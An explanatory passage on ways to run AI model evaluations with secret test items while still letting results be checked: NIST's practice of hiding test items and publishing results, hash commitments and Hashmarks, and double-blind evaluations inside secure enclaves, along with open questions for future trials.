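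Testers can get many of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by hiding the test items and publishing nearly everything else. NIST has tested face-recognition software this way for years. It keeps the test images secret, runs every company's software under the same conditions and publishes detailed results. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the design of a newer NIST pilot that covered seven applications from five organisations. When a test measures dangerous abilities, testers may also need to redact parts of the design, but a second trusted laboratory could still repeat the test with the same secret items.

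Cryptography offers other ways. A hash function turns any text into a short code that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to turn back into the text. If a tester publishes the hash of a secret test before using it and releases the test later, anyone can confirm that the tester didn't change the test after seeing the results. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing questions on sensitive topics with only the hashes of their answers, so that anyone could grade a model without seeing an answer key. The answers have to be hard to guess, though, because a computer can hash all million six-digit numbers in about a second and see which one matches.

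The most ambitious approach keeps the developer from seeing the test and the tester from seeing the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a trial at Google that uses a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that not even its operator should be able to read. Both sides approve the code that will run there. The model's weights and the questions become readable inside the enclave only after the hardware proves that it is running that code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the model's responses. An earlier trial by Anthropic and AISI, in 2024,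 used only public material, so neither risked exposing a secret.

The Google pilot used a small model on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators still depended partly on the company they were checking. Two of Open Philanthropy's questions remain for the next trials: how testers can verify that the version in the enclave is the one customers use, and how they can test agents that rely on outside tools, since every message to such a tool could carry part of the test out of the enclave.
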